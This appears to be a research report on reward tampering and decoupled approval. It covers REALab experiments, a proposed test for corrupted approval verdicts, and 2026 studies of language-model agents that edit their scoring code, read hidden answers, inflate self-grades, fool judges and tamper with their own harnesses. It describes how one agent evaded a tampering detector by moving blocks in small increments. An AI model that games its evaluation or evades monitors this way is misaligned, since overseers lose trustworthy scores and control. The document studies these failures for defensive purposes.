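To test whether a training rule still rewards tampering, an experimenter can train agents in an environment where they can interfere with their own feedback, and count how often they do. *REALab* describes a simulator built for such tests, and Uesato and colleagues used the simulator in 2020 for their main test of decoupled approval.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

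The agent in REALab moves around a 3D room and collects apples. The program stores the agent's feedback as the distance between a base block and an offset block.

At each step, the program writes new feedback by placing the offset block at the right distance from the base block's original position, but the learning algorithm measures from the base block's current position. Pushing the offset block therefore corrupts only one step's reading, because the next write puts it back. Pushing the base block shifts every later reading, because the program never moves it back. Moving the offset block can represent interference with one rating, and moving the base block can represent a lasting change in the user's preferences.

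Tampering is the difference between the value the program wrote and the value the algorithm read. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if that difference exceeded 10 at any point. The measure also counts an agent that bumps into a block by accident, so *REALab* (Kumar and colleagues) recommends comparing each agent with a baseline and checking how well it does the task.

### The Unlock Door results

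In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 point lie in a large room, and an apple worth 10 lies behind a locked door. The agent unlocks the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the 10-point apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
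| ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| secure rewards that the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The figures are averages over two training runs, measured over 5,000 episodes once training had settled. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percent between runs, except for the standard agent, whose rate varied by 20 percent across three runs. The fall in tampering from 18 to 6 percent is therefore probably real, though two runs is a small sample. The gain in return, from 13.4 to 13.7, could be chance, because returns varied by up to 1 point.

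The decoupled Q-learning agent tampered twice as often as the agent with secure rewards. Uesato and colleagues think the importance-sampling correction may work less well with a neural network than with a table.

A second task, Seek-Avoid, used an approver trained to avoid tampering. The standard agent tampered in 68 percent of episodes, while each approval-trained agent tampered in 1 to 3 percent, with or without decoupling. This result is weak evidence about decoupling, because the approver already gave tampering low approval. Deliberators who recognize alterations could hide a failure of decoupling in the same way, so a test should include an approver that ignores tampering.

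Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random problems, each with ten states and four actions. Decoupled policy-gradient agents earned more than 80 percent of the approver's return in every problem, while ordinary approval agents did so in 35 percent of them. The corruption depended only on the new state and was therefore the same for every query, so the result confirms the proof but does not test its main assumption.

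### The detector that the agent learned to bypass

The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. Uesato and colleagues first tested it on a standard agent that it had not seen in training, and it detected every episode with tampering. They then gave the standard agent a penalty that grew with the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode when that probability passed 0.5.

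An agent trained against the detector still tampered without triggering it in 46 percent of episodes. This agent spun between the two blocks and moved each a little at a time, whereas the standard agent moved just one block to its target position.

The agent learned this later in training than the standard agent learned to tamper, so a designer who stopped early might have concluded that the penalty worked. An experimenter can avoid this mistake by keeping the measure of tampering out of the training signal. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest using a detector after training to decide whether to deploy an agent.

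### What the blocks leave untested

The approver in these experiments was a pre-trained network that answered within the step. It received the agent's view of the room directly, not through blocks, and it consulted no records that the agent could edit. The experiments therefore did not test delay or forged evidence, two of the main risks for a long deliberation.

The blocks also limit how an agent can tamper. It can shift all later feedback by a constant, but it cannot permanently raise the feedback on chosen actions alone. An agent can also solve the tasks without ever noticing the blocks, whereas a bookkeeping agent handles its records at every step. The researchers had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because agents did not learn that tampering was possible when the blocks were too far away. The measured rates therefore depend partly on that distance.

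Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test". An agent design that fails the test is probably unsafe elsewhere, but one that passes may still fail in the real world.

### A test for a deliberating approver

The test below and its numbers are additions to the published work. The test checks whether tampering raises the verdict on tampering more than the verdict on doing the task.

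1. Save a complete copy of the environment in state S, take the snapshot, and store the deliberation's seeds.
2. Start two copies of the environment. Make the agent work in one and alter the records in the other.
3. In each copy, have the deliberators rate both working and altering, using the same seeds in both copies.
4. Record the four reports that reach the learning algorithm.

Write r(a, k) for the average report on query k after executed action a. The difference of differences is

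D = [r(alter, alter) − r(alter, work)] − [r(work, alter) − r(work, work)].

In the original ledger example, the alteration adds 10 to every report, so D = (10 − 11) − (0 − 1) = 0. If it adds 10 only to reports on altering, D = (10 − 1) − (0 − 1) = 10. The true verdicts cancel, so the experimenter does not need to know them.

D also predicts whether training will favor working or altering the records. Let g be the lead of working over altering in the copy where the agent worked. If the agent alters the records with probability q, the average lead is g − qD. In the table, g is 1.

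| Corruption caused by altering | D | Lead at q = 5% | Lead at q = 20% | Lead at q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds 10 to every report | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| adds 10 to every report, with reports capped at 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| forged snapshot adds 3 to reports on altering | 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| adds 10 only to reports on altering | 10 | 0.5 | −1 | −4 |

A positive D is therefore not always a failure. Training favours altering only when qD exceeds g, which never happens with the cap, even though D is 1.

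If the deliberation is exactly repeatable, four verdicts are enough to calculate D for one state and one set of seeds. If verdicts vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, and the experimenter runs n deliberations for each of the four combinations, the standard error of D is 2/√n. Sixteen deliberations per combination, or 64 in total, reduce it to 0.5. A measured D of 0 would then make a true value above 1 unlikely. If each deliberation takes an hour, running them one after another would take 64 hours.

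The experimenter can also find out where corruption enters by comparing three versions of each verdict: the one from a rerun on a sealed copy of the inputs, the one the original deliberation produced, and the one the learning algorithm received. If the first two differ, something changed the original deliberation's inputs or its computer. If the last two differ, something changed the report, as when an agent moves a block in REALab.

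D can be 0 even when training rewards the wrong action. If a persuasive proposal makes the deliberators rate altering at 3 and working at 1 regardless of what the agent has just done, both differences are 2 and D is 0. The experimenter therefore also has to check g, for example by asking auditors who know about the alteration to rate both actions.

### Varying the starting rate, the delay and the records

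We can use measurements of D to predict what training will reward, then test the prediction with training runs. Each run needs two comparison agents, one trained by ordinary approval and one trained on verdicts that nothing can corrupt.

A designer who tests only agents that rarely tamper could miss self-aggrandizing corruption. With a D of 10, the threshold is a starting tampering rate of 10 percent, so decoupled training should teach an agent that starts at 5 percent to work and one that starts at 20 percent to tamper. Ordinary approval should teach both to tamper. With a D of 0, decoupled training should teach both to work.

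**Delay.** Suppose the agent alters the records on 5 percent of steps, and one or more alterations while a query is pending add a total of 10 to a report on altering. The chance of at least one alteration is 5 percent for a wait of one step, 9.75 percent for two and 14.3 percent for three, so training should change direction between two and three steps. The runs should also compare an agent that can read its pending queries with one that cannot, and updates with and without the correction for an outdated policy.

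**Editable records.** Separate runs could let the agent edit nothing, only the reports, only the stored snapshot, or only the live ledger. The ledger needs two versions, one that the experimenter restores after every step and one that keeps the agent's changes. If changes are kept, both copies of the environment may already contain an old alteration, in which case D will not reveal it. The experimenter can look for a fall in g instead. In the running example, false entries reduce g from 1 to −2.

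Repeating the whole test with deliberations of a minute, an hour and a day would show whether longer thought makes corruption smaller or more uneven.

### Language-model agents that can reach their evaluation

Recent studies show that language-model agents often exploit a weak evaluation when they have access to it. None of these studies draws a separate query action, so they provide evidence about how agents behave and which defences work, but not about decoupling.

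In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve a machine learning model by editing its code. The folder they worked in also held the program that computed their score. Agents built on two open models, TinyLlama and Qwen, changed how that program computed or reported the score in about half of their episodes, without being told to. When the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of the program kept outside the folder, none of these changes affected it, but the median running time rose by 25 to 31 percent.

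They also ran a scripted attack that edited the scoring program and read the test answers during training. The outside copy stopped only the edits, and blocking access to the answers stopped only the reading. This supports protecting a deliberating approver's report and evidence separately. The unscripted agents never tried to read the answers, so their result does not test the block on access.

In a test where an honest solution was available, exploit rates varied sharply with how each model was trained. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks such as searching logs and speeding up programs. Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base design but had much less reinforcement learning, exploited the evaluation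 in 0.6 percent of runs. Tampering with the scoring code was one of six kinds of exploit and the main one for OpenAI's o3. Skipping steps and using leaked answers were the most common overall.

Stricter checks, protected scoring files and reduced file access together cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with almost no loss in task success. But on harder versions of the tasks, the two Claude models that had previously shown no exploits reached rates of 1.8 and 1.2 percent. An agent that passes a tampering test on easy bookkeeping may therefore still tamper when the work is harder to do honestly.

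Newer agents score much worse on a broader test, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), which planted opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of task. Overall cheating rates for nine agents ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. These rates are not comparable with Thaman's, because *CheatBench* included clues that led to the forbidden material. Most of the cheating was reading a reference answer, which does not alter the judge.

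The most relevant task for a separated judge is a drawing competition in which agents could find the hidden scoring criteria. Claude Fable 5.1 read them in 90 percent of episodes, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. An agent that knows the criteria can write proposals to suit them, and decoupling would not stop this. Agents that said they suspected the task was testing their honesty did not cheat less, which is mildly reassuring if you rely on such tests.

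### Judges that the agent cannot alter

Taking the judge out of the agent's control removes some of the incentive to inflate scores. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in three ways. In the first, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In the second, it graded itself but received an outside score as its reward. In the third, it received the outside score and gave no grade.

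When Llama's own grade was its reward on a summarizing task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score, which measured word overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. When the outside score was the reward instead, it was about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded the outside score by 0.92 on average when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they did not. The 0.55 gap may overstate how much the model overrated its summaries, because even a good summary rarely gets an outside score close to 1.

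Africa and Ting describe the outside score as decoupled from the grade, but they did not sample a second action. Their result supports keeping the agent from writing its own verdict. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence whether developers deploy it, even if the grades don't affect its reward.

A judge can still reward bad answers even when the model being trained has no way to alter it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models to solve school mathematics problems, using fixed language models as judges. The judges received the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer, and replied yes or no. The table gives results for the smallest model (half a billion parameters) before training and after 150 steps.

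| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The trained model could not change the judge or its report, so D would be 0 in all three cases. Training rewarded wrong answers because the judges accepted them. In one example, with a somewhat larger model, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution whose only mistake was in the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less. Training on correct labels did not measurably improve the smallest model either, so the judge is not the only reason it failed to get better. With correct labels, though, it still got 32 percent right at the end.

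Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with judges of 1.7 billion parameters. Models trained against judges that reasoned first reached a higher peak quality, as rated by a stronger judge, than models trained against judges that did not. But the quality of the models trained against reasoning judges then declined, even as the training judge's scores rose. A designer could watch for this by having a better-informed panel rate a sample of queries throughout training.

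Some models also reason explicitly about the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites evidence that several frontier models reasoned about their grader unprompted at intermediate stages of training. It uses the term "reward-seeker" for a model that learns what its grader rewards and aims for that instead of the intended behaviour. A low starting rate of tampering offers less protection with such a model, as with Christiano's Arthur.

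### Agents that change their own software

Changes made at earlier steps are the hardest to test for, but agents that rewrite their own software provide some evidence about them. Such an agent repeatedly edits its harness and keeps the versions that score best. The harness is the program that runs the language model, gives it tools and scores the results.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model to audit published records from five systems. The auditor found tampering in 18.3 to 84.6 percent of iterations, depending on the system. The category is broad and includes skipping a required procedure or attributing a result to the wrong source, as well as overwriting a score.

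In tests with planted edits, the auditor found 74.9 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless ones. If each harmless edit independently had a 6.3 percent chance of being flagged, the auditor would flag a change containing ten harmless edits 48 percent of the time (this report's calculation). The planted harmless edits closely resembled tampering, so the real false-alarm rate is probably lower, but the highest figures may still be inflated.

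The more important finding here is that tampering persisted even though agents were selected for high scores. In the two systems with the longest runs, the best final agents still contained an average of 5.2 and 3.5 instances of tampering. Some had entered within the first ten iterations and survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations.

In these systems the agent could edit the program that judged it. A sealed deliberation would prevent that, but changes could still accumulate in the same way in the records that the deliberators read. A test that restores those records after every step would miss this, so some runs should let changes build up for at least a hundred steps before the experimenter measures the verdicts again.
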